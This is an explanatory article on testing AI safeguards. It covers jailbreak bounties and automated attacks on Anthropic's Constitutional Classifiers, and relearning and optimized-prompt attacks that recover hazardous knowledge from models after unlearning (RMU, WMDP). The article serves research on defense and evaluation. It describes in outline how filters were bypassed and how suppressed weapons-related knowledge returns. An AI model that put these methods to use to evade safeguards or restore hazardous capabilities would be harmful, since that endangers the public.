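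Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have updated them after the first success.

### The successor and its test results

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered invited participants up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The announcement gives no results, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later reported tests of four systems, the oldest of which protected that model. They found that attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. To counter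 these attacks, they use an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt.

An exchange classifier takes more compute, so the final version first checks all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The probe sends only about 5.5% of the traffic on to a larger classifier.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost relative to the oldest system |
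|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions at half detail, and as a universal jailbreak if it gets answers to all eight. The rows are not strictly comparable because the maximum reward rose to $35,000 for the last two systems, and Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the questions.

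Anthropic reports that the final version adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. Compared with the oldest system in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

The evidence that the final version is more robust is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report that it had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, but that rate is based on one discovered vulnerability. If the final version were as vulnerable as the oldest one, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would see one or none about 12% of the time even if the queries were independent. We can't distinguish it from the two-stage system at all with these data.

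### What an attack costs, and for whom

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, but whoever found the one high-risk vulnerability needed only 30. On the oldest system, the people who found the four universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. That average is a better estimate of the time a skilled attacker needs than total hours, which mostly count the time of people who didn't succeed.

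The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI companies, built an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the classifier blocked each query. Its paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack broke Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries at a cost of about $330. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

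The $330 excludes the months of research behind the method. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. UK AISI adds that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, so the attack doesn't refute a claim limited to such attackers. But the research only has to be done once. Anyone who obtained working code would pay only to run it, which is why the institute withheld some details. A claim that a jailbreak is expensive therefore needs to specify for which attacker, and whether someone else has already done the research.

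An attack that sends hundreds of thousands of similar queries should be easy to notice, and UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a defense of this kind in November, in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. The defense groups similar queries from all users and has a language model judge each group. It cut the success rate of UK AISI's attack from 77% to 0%, and of another automated attack from 80% to 9%. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the grouping, success rates rose as high as 100%. The defense also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the single-query classifier did.

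Grouping queries by similarity does not reliably stop attackers who expect it. The result does not show that Anthropic's monitoring would fail, because Sabolić and colleagues attacked defenses they had built themselves, using general-purpose models with instructions instead of classifiers trained for the task. They also gave the defender no account information, which a real company has. Defenses that connect queries differently may work better.

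### What thousands of failed hours support

If every hour of the first bounty had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, then by the rule of three, no successes in 4,720 hours puts the rate below about one per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. The public demo then produced one in 3,700 hours, which is consistent with that limit. Anyone who took the first result to mean that the method was secure would have been proved wrong within days of its publication.

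The result depends on who spent the hours, as well as how many they spent. Participants in the bounty sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program found several for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The first bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for a security specialist, and many participants earned nothing. Sharma and colleagues concede that better-paid testers might have found stronger attacks. Someone who wanted to use a jailbreak, or could sell it for more than the bounty, would have no reason to report it, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence about those people than about hobbyists.

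The evidence also gets weaker with time, because attackers learn from each other and get better tools while the company changes the classifiers and the model behind them. The conditions of a result get lost as others repeat it. Sabolić and colleagues write that no participant in Anthropic's bounty program found a universal jailbreak, although the table above lists five.

The attackers' hours are still useful evidence because they rule out the possibility that any competent person can break the system in an afternoon, which was normal for earlier models. How much a given number of failed attacks should change someone's confidence depends on how likely those attackers were to succeed if the system was weak. The same calculation applies when the attackers are AI agents.

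### Why ciphers earned more trust

Confidence in ciphers also comes largely from failed attacks. The US government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001 after a public competition. Nobody has proved that it is secure, but over the next two decades cryptographers worldwide published no practical attack on the cipher itself. Banks and governments rely on it for that reason. A few more years of bounties may not justify the same trust in a jailbreak filter.

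AES has stayed the same, so an attack that failed in 2005 still counts as evidence for the security of the cipher in use today. Cunningham and colleagues tested four different systems for one paper, and each change makes earlier failed attacks weaker evidence. On the other hand, Anthropic can retrain a classifier soon after a break, while replacing a cipher takes years. But a company that relies on quick repairs is claiming that it will notice attacks in time, which is different from claiming that attacks are difficult.

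Cryptographers can also explain more precisely why an attack on a cipher should be hard. Diffie–Hellman relies on a mathematical problem, and each failed attempt to solve that problem is evidence for the security of every system built on it. AES doesn't rely on such a problem, but its designers could show that certain known families of attack don't work, and cryptographers can see how much margin is left by attacking weakened versions with fewer rounds of scrambling. Nobody has named a hard problem that an attacker must solve to get past a classifier, and the history of image classifiers gives little reason to expect one.

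Cryptographers also work in the open, so one group can build on another's failed attack. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which now pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological threats, sign a non-disclosure agreement. They need permission to publish details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. There are good reasons for secrecy when a working attack yields weapons advice, but it means that fewer people attack the system and outsiders can't check how hard the participants tried.

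### Deciding without a proof

A company has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could trust its filters as much as a cipher. Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to show what imperfect filters can achieve. If making a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. They call the calculation illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because it works on every step.

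The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how such a decision can go wrong when people disagree about what counts as a break. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and that the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. The government acted because of a report that researchers at Amazon had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that the restriction on cyberattacks was bypassed within days.

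Anthropic disagreed. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin. In the company's view, the Amazon technique had bypassed only that margin. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding, and restored the model on July 1. As of June 30, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

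Both descriptions can be true, because a filter can be bypassed even if a broad bypass takes a lot of work. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however completely it defeats the filter. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but the score measures the harm from a break and would fall if a competitor released an equally capable model with no filter.

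## Unlearning tested by retraining on independent facts

A claim that unlearning worked is stronger than a claim that a jailbreak filter works, because it implies that the knowledge is gone from the weights and that neither a clever prompt nor further training would bring it back.

An unlearned model can answer wrongly because the information has been removed from its weights, or because the information is still there but suppressed, meaning the model has learned not to use it when certain topics come up. Someone who only asks questions may not be able to tell the difference. An attacker who retrains the model can, because suppressed knowledge may return after a little training on almost anything, while removed knowledge can return only if the new training data contains it.

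### RMU, gradient difference and the WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of test questions and an unlearning method, and later studies use both. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the questions are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone cause great harm. There are 3,260 multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

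The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. It minimizes

$$
\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{forget text}} \| h(t) - c\,u \|^2 \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{retain text}} \| h(t) - h_0(t) \|^2
$$

where h(t) is the activation at token t in a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the same activation in the original model, u is a fixed random vector, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a meaningless vector, so the later layers receive noise and the model produces nonsense. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

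Gradient difference, a simpler method, raises the model's prediction error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. It does this by minimizing −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where L is the prediction error and α sets the weight of the retain set.

Neither objective measures whether the facts are still in the weights. RMU can succeed by changing a few layers so that they scramble hazardous text, while leaving the facts intact elsewhere in the network. *Representational Inertia* (2026) examined an RMU model whose low score came from changes to three neighboring blocks of layers. Restoring the original version of one block raised accuracy from about 30% to as much as 63%.

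### Asking the question differently

The easiest test for suppression is to reword the question. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, translated questions, turned them into poems, removed technical terms, or put five solved examples before them. They report that such changes can increase accuracy more than tenfold, but some of the increases are weak evidence that the knowledge survived. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 14.6% on the WMDP biology questions after RMU and 29.3% when the questions were translated into Hindi. The first score is below chance because the model often gave no usable answer. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy fell from 39.1% to 32.1% with the translation, so its overall score rose only because it answered more questions.

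*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by also measuring the probabilities the model gave to the four letters. Of eight methods, ELM clearly failed. Adding irrelevant Hindi text before the question raised its accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The same attack did not work on RMU, and small classifiers trained to predict the right answer from RMU's activations also failed. Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly.

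Rewording the questions may also be the wrong way to vary the test. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that a deleted fact is often easier to recover with multi-step questions that depend on it than with direct questions.

### Ten unrelated examples

When Jang and colleagues reached their conclusion about RMU, retraining had already refuted it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material and recovered most of its hazardous capabilities. Those examples could not have taught the model the hazardous knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

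Doshi and Stickland got the same result with ordinary web text. After 1,000 training steps, the RMU version of Zephyr scored 65.7% on biology, compared with 66.3% for the original. On a wider set of biology questions, 100 steps were enough for most of the models they tested. The training took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

Training on unrelated text can bring back specific facts that a model had unlearned. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied this in a network small enough to inspect directly. Fine-tuning on unrelated material moved the weights almost straight back along the path that the erasure had taken. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related explanation, in which a common unlearning method leaves the model in a narrow dip of its training objective, so even a small change to the weights is enough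 to undo the unlearning.

### A definition of removal

These experiments showed that particular methods had failed, but not how to measure removal in general. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, October 2024) proposed a definition of removal and a test based on it.

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had instead been founded in 1949 and every document said so, a model trained on those documents would have slightly different weights. If unlearning really removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the weights after unlearning which history the model came from. The weights may still vary because training involves chance, but that variation must not depend on the founding year.

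Formally, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. Deeb and Roger require

$$
I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0
$$

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only when they are independent. The definition makes sense only for answers that nobody could guess. Anyone who knows what the organization does can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to erase that.

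Nobody can check this equation directly for a large model, because that would require training the model many times in both histories. But as with robustness, a single attack can disprove a claim of removal. The attack can be any procedure that gets the answer from the weights more often than guessing would.

### Facts for the attacker and facts held back

An attacker who retrained the model on the deleted facts could not tell whether it had remembered the answers or just learned them. Deeb and Roger therefore split the facts at random into two sets, T and V. They made the model unlearn both, retrained it on T alone, and measured its accuracy on V. If the model had only learned to suppress such facts in general, retraining on T should undo that. If the facts are independent, retraining on T should not teach the model anything about V. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain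 in 1975 does not help date the release of Pac-Man.

Independent facts are hard to collect. WMDP contains near-duplicates and groups of questions that rely on the same skill, so Deeb and Roger filtered its biology and cybersecurity questions and kept 785 of the 3,260. They also used 20th-century events and their years, and questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. For MMLU, they put different subjects in T and V. Each dataset had 628 items in T and 157 in V. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a model that has lost a fact should fail in any format.

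The fourth set consisted of invented people with random birth years. No model had seen these people before, so Deeb and Roger could run a control in which they trained a model that knew none of the birth years on T and tested it on V. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2%, compared with 25% from guessing, so training on T taught the model little or nothing about V. They could not run this control on the other three sets, because the model had learned those facts in pretraining. For those sets, one could still object that retraining taught the model some of the knowledge it seemed to recover.

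### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarized each result as a recovery rate:

$$
\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}
$$

The original model gets the same retraining so that any general benefit, such as practice with multiple-choice questions, affects both numbers.

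The researchers tested RMU, gradient difference and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. They tuned each method to reduce the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. In one test on the dated events, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the unlearned facts.

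The recovery rate does not subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 57%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 38%. Counting only accuracy above chance, still about 80% of the knowledge came back in this example.

The invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning, gave a different result. After unlearning, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%, close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspected that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so unlearning can reverse it more easily. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then delete them make unlearning look more effective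 than it is.

An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and some names turned out to appear more than once with different birthdays. Fixing this changed the result. As with the image-classifier attack that exceeded its limit, someone could check a published attack and find the mistake.

### What a low score leaves open

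High accuracy on V after retraining on T shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, provided that T and V are independent. Low accuracy shows only that this retraining did not recover it. Deeb and Roger wrote that their test does not guarantee removal. They described an unlearning method that would defeat it by hiding each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on T would then recover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden.

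Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case of this kind. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the invented birthdays until it scored 98%, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The knowledge was certainly still there, because the layers that held it had not changed. The model also had to keep other birthdays, so it could not hide all of them. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%. The test thus passed a fairly hard check, though Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well this carries over to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

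The low recovery rates for gradient difference on birthdays could therefore mean either that unlearning removed the facts or that the attack failed to recover them. The best comparison would be a model that never saw the forgotten data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses such a model as its ideal, since harmless fine-tuning should not bring back what a model never learned. But for knowledge learned in pretraining, making such a model would require repeating pretraining without that data.

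### Methods that claim lasting removal

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, JensUn, as "almost irreversible". JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea", using a loss with an upper limit so that long training does less damage. Two of the coauthors, Croce and Hein, built the AutoAttack suite for image classifiers, and their evaluation of JensUn is similarly strict. It uses 100 questions on five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, and counts a fact as known if the model correctly answers any of many rewordings. Before unlearning, Llama 3.2 3B scored 76%.

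JensUn reduced the score to 0%. Training on unrelated data then raised it to 3%, but training on the retain set raised it to 23%. When unlearning ran twice as long, the score after training on the retain set was 3%. Singh and colleagues also retrained on the forgotten questions from two of the topics and tested the other three, much like Deeb and Roger's test. The score was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. They held back about 60 questions, so these scores correspond to roughly three and nine correct answers.

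These are good results, and the model's general abilities stayed nearly intact. But the score was higher after the longer attack, and there is no evidence that it stops rising at 1,000 steps. There is also no particular reason to expect that training a model to give a stock reply removes the knowledge.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from an explanation of why relearning is so easy. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Most unlearning methods mainly change the activations along the high-variance directions, and relearning restores those first. In their simplified model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k after n steps is about

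$$
1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, n}
$$

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore steers unlearning into the low-variance directions.

They tested it with Deeb and Roger's split on the dated events and a further filtered version of the WMDP questions. The scores below are the average probability the model gives to the right answer. The best combination adds MCU to two earlier techniques, one that disrupts the model's internal outputs and another, CIR, that filters the training updates.

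| Forgotten facts | Original model | RMU, before and after retraining | Best combination with MCU, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Dated events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The RMU columns broadly confirm what Deeb and Roger found. The scores in the last column are much closer to guessing than to the original scores, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than two points. Most of the improvement comes from the earlier techniques, since the same combination without MCU ended at 37.2%, 29.7% and 39.4%. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the post-retraining cybersecurity score by less than a point.

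This is some of the best evidence so far that unlearning can survive retraining, but it is not evidence of zero mutual information. The held-back fifth contains only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. By the formula above, an attacker who trains a hundred times longer would also reverse 90% of the change along the low-variance directions. Xiao and colleagues reply that the training signal along those directions mostly cancels out between examples, so more steps would not help much. This argument relies on simplifying assumptions about how the network learns. They also tried an attack adapted to their method, but they ran all of these attacks themselves. Given the history of image-classifier defenses, there is good reason to wait for attacks by other researchers.

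### Strong scores that fail under retraining

In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) report that their unlearning method got the best overall scores on most of the standard benchmarks they used. One is TOFU, in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and the method must then delete some of those authors. BLADE also held up well against reworded questions, jailbreak prompts and optimized strings of text. They then trained the unlearned model for one pass on the forget set, the data it was supposed to lose, and its scores got worse. They acknowledge that the method is susceptible to relearning, and suspect that it stops as soon as the visible traces of the data are gone, with no safety margin. Because this attack used the deleted data itself, it cannot show whether the model recalled the answers or learned them again.

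The standard scores hinted at suppression even before the attack. TOFU comes with a reference model that never saw the deleted authors. On the smallest deletion task, that model gave the right answers an average probability of 16.6%, because some answers are easy to guess. BLADE gave them 0.2%, far too low to be explained by not having learned the answers. The benchmark's combined score is nevertheless higher for BLADE (0.808) than for the reference model (0.655), so it rewards pushing the probability of right answers below that of a model that never learned them.

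### Resistance that comes from damage

A low score after retraining can also mean that the model is broken. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much accuracy returned on the WMDP questions. RMU regained 27 percentage points and a variant of it regained 30. Gradient difference and two other methods regained about one point or less, but the perplexity of those three models, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 100 to 1,000 times higher than before. They could not recover the answers because unlearning had destroyed most of their general ability.

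Retraining also recovered almost nothing after three other methods, but only because they had barely changed the model, so it had never lost the knowledge. A recovery of zero is therefore uninformative unless the testers also report the model's accuracy before the attack and its performance on unrelated tasks.

This explains why two tests of gradient difference seem to conflict. Deeb and Roger let the method do only limited damage to the model, and the pretrained knowledge came back. Ataee and Triantafillou tested a version that had severely damaged the model, and the knowledge did not come back. Jang and colleagues had also suspected that damage explained why four methods resisted their prompts, because the models scored lower on general questions. Damage may also explain why unrelated training raised the RMU model's score only from 12% to 14% in tests by Singh and colleagues, since that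 model had lost ten points on MMLU. It does not explain the results for JensUn or the best MCU combination, because those models kept most of their general ability.

### How hard the attackers tried

The attacks differ so much in data and effort that their results cannot be ranked on a single scale.

| Test | What the attacker trained on | Amount of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues, RMU | Unrelated examples | Ten examples | Most hazardous capabilities return |
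| Doshi and Stickland, RMU | Unrelated web text | 1,000 steps | 14.6% → 65.7% (originally 66.3%) |
| Deeb and Roger, three methods | 628 independent facts | Six passes at each of six learning rates | Recovery rate of at least 88% on pretrained facts |
| Singh and colleagues, JensUn | Forgotten questions on two of five topics | 200 or 1,000 steps | 5% or 15% on the other topics (originally 76%) |
| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, BLADE | The forget set itself | One pass at one learning rate | Scores get worse |

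A successful attack is more damaging when it needs only a small budget. Anyone can obtain ten unrelated examples, so the result of Łucki and colleagues rules out even a modest claim for RMU on a model that users can retrain. But a failed attack with a small budget is almost no evidence of removal, because even 1,000 steps is little for someone who has downloaded the weights and can keep trying for months.

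The choice of fine-tuning settings can matter as much as the number of steps. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They searched over more learning rates and training lengths than they had for the other methods, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A designer who tried only one learning rate might have reported that RepNoise worked.

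## Unlearning tests that may teach the model the answers

A successful attack on an image classifier is easy to check, but a successful relearning attack is harder to interpret. Repeating the relearning attack confirms only that the unlearned model's score goes up. The score could rise because the right answers were still in the weights or because the attacker's training put them there.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many published attacks on unlearning leave open whether the model still had the knowledge or the test taught it. Much of their argument concerns *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, which used both retraining and optimized prompts to bring back knowledge that RMU was supposed to remove. If Feng and colleagues are right, some reported failures of unlearning are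 false positives.

### Training on invented authors

Feng and colleagues generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 had never seen these authors, and facts about one should not reveal facts about another, but its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly. Someone who ran the same training on a model that had unlearned TOFU might see a similar rise and report that the model still had the knowledge.

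Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations but do not identify them. The model may have got used to answering with a letter, or it may have learned to pick the longest option, which can tend to be the right one in machine-written questions. It may also have been trained on questions about the same people it was tested on. They say that the questions concern different people, but they do not describe splitting the questions by author, and 500 questions picked at random would cover about 94% of the authors. Whatever the cause, a model with nothing to remember improved, so a rise on held-out questions does not prove recall.

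Ataee and Triantafillou, for example, interpret a rise in accuracy after relearning as forgotten content coming back. That interpretation is safe only if the training data could not have caused the rise.

For RMU it probably could not. Łucki and colleagues used ten passages of ordinary biology text to raise accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 61.6%, or about 400 more right answers. Ten passages of at most 1,024 tokens could hardly contain 400 answers, and plain text gives no practice with multiple choice. (Feng and colleagues cite a figure of 62.4% and attribute it to five examples from the retain set. Those five examples came from the forget set, which makes that figure the weaker evidence.)

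### How much a prompt can carry

Prompt attacks seem to avoid the problem because they don't change the weights. Łucki and colleagues assumed that such attacks can recover only knowledge that unlearning left in the weights. One of their attacks, enhanced GCG, searches for a string of about 100 tokens to prepend to every question. They optimized the string on six questions, using the original model as a guide. The string raised the RMU model's accuracy on the whole biology set to 53.9%.

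Feng and colleagues object that the string itself could contain the answers. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits. With a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens, each token in the string can carry about 15 bits. For some 1,300 questions and an accuracy of 55%, they compare

$$
\underbrace{1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}}_{\text{needed for the answers}}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
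\underbrace{100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}}_{\text{available in the string}}
$$

The answers would fit easily, not just barely as this estimate suggests, because scoring 55% doesn't require knowing 55% of the answers. Someone who knew 520 of the 1,300 answers and guessed the rest would get another 195 right on average, for a total of 715, or 55%. Storing those 520 answers takes 1,040 bits, and the most efficient code possible would need only about 380 bits to reach the same score.

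But we can't infer what this string contained from how much a string can hold. The optimizer could have put answers into it only if it had access to them, and it used the original model's replies and activations on only six questions, although that model knew many of the other answers. The RMU model would also have had to decode those other answers from a code that nobody had taught it. A simpler explanation is that the string kept the model from recognizing hazardous questions and scrambling them, which is what Łucki and colleagues designed it to do.

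Feng and colleagues also tried to show injection in practice. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then optimized a prefix on that copy using seven of the questions. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They conclude that an optimized prompt can inject knowledge. However, the ordinary model had not unlearned anything, so the prefix may have helped it use what it already knew. To rule this out, they needed to optimize a prefix in the same way on a copy that had not seen the answers, and they report no such control. Their experiment therefore has the same gap they criticize in other people's work. The bit estimate shows that injection is possible in principle, so an attack with a long optimized prompt needs a control. Neither the estimate nor the experiment shows that injection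 happened in the attack on RMU.

### The same knowledge in another format

Feng and colleagues also found that results depend on how the model has to answer. With the enhanced GCG prefix, accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote. Similarly, retraining restored most of the original accuracy when the model answered by letter, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The gap was largest for models unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely.

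In another test, they searched for the shortest extra text that would make a model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough. RMU and NPO both reduced the success rate slightly when the correct letter only had to score higher than the other three, and a lot when it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate, but NPO raised it above that of the original model. Comparing the two methods in only one of these formats could therefore be misleading.

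If injection has been ruled out, a model that picks the right letter 54% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, must still contain some of the information. Feng and colleagues say we can't conclude this because the model fails to write out the answer. But that failure only shows that an attack in a second format didn't work, which doesn't undo the evidence from the multiple-choice test.

Written answers matter more than multiple-choice answers for judging danger, because someone who wants instructions has no list of options to choose from. Łucki and colleagues found that some prefixes restored the RMU model's ability to hold a conversation, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

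The format of the training data can also affect whether a tester finds remaining knowledge. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when the training data has the same format as the data used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know that format may stop too early and report that the knowledge is gone.

### Models that never knew

The most direct control is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. If that model's score rises as much as the unlearned model's, the attack taught it the answers.

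Such models are easy to make for invented facts. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes 30 models trained with the TOFU facts and 30 trained without them, and tests whether a measure of unlearning can distinguish the two groups. It also compares how fast an unlearned model relearns the facts with how fast a model that never saw them learns them. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures on two groups of the same kind and ranked its own first.

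A control guards against false positives, but a weak attack can still miss knowledge that remains in the model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it no longer produced a memorized secret, then trained it on related text that did not contain the secret. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.0026, and in a randomly initialized control it stayed below 0.016. However, a probe of the edited model's internal state still scored 1.000, which is evidence that the secret remained despite the low probability. One training step on the secret also brought it back, but this is weaker evidence than the probe because training on a secret can teach it to any model.

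### A limit on injected information

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, but they concede that their own bit counts are rough. A better measure for retraining comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Fabien Roger, who designed the test of retraining on independent facts with Aghyad Deeb, is a coauthor. They define

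$$
\text{EDL} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}
$$

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits the model needs to predict the i-th answer just before training on it, and L_test is the average number it needs for new answers once training is over. The difference is the information that the model took from the training data and can use on new examples. If the answers are random, the expected difference is zero, however long the training lasts.

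In an invented example, a model that has suppressed its knowledge is trained on 600 four-option questions. It needs 2 bits for each of the first 20 answers. By then it has stopped suppressing, and it needs half a bit for each later answer, including answers to new questions. The total for the 600 answers is 330 bits. The trained model would need 300 bits for the same answers, so training has added 30 bits. On 150 new questions, the trained model saves 225 bits compared with guessing. If the answers are independent and follow no pattern, the 30 bits added by training can't account for this saving, so most of the information must have been in the model already.

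The condition about patterns is essential because a rule like "pick the longest option" takes only a few bits to learn but would improve the score throughout a badly written test. Donoway and colleagues make a similar point with a simplified model in which one example is enough to determine which of many possible rules applies. A limit on injected information therefore can't replace independent facts or a control model. Donoway and colleagues' measure applies to training, so prompt attacks would need a different one.

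### How far independent facts meet the objection

Deeb and Roger anticipated much of this criticism by running a control on invented birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored only slightly above guessing after retraining. Even that small gain may be chance, because they put the uncertainty of their scores at up to 5.5 points and the best of several runs tends to be a lucky one. RMU's high recovery rate on the same birthdays is therefore very hard to explain as injection, and it is the cleanest evidence in this dispute that an unlearning method hid knowledge instead of removing it.

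The test also shows why counting bits is too crude a way to judge whether retraining taught the model the answers. The 628 answers used for retraining contain 1,256 bits, four times the 314 bits needed for the 157 held-out answers, so the attacker had enough capacity to inject all the held-out answers. The retraining is a fair test only because knowing the answers in one set doesn't help predict those in the other.

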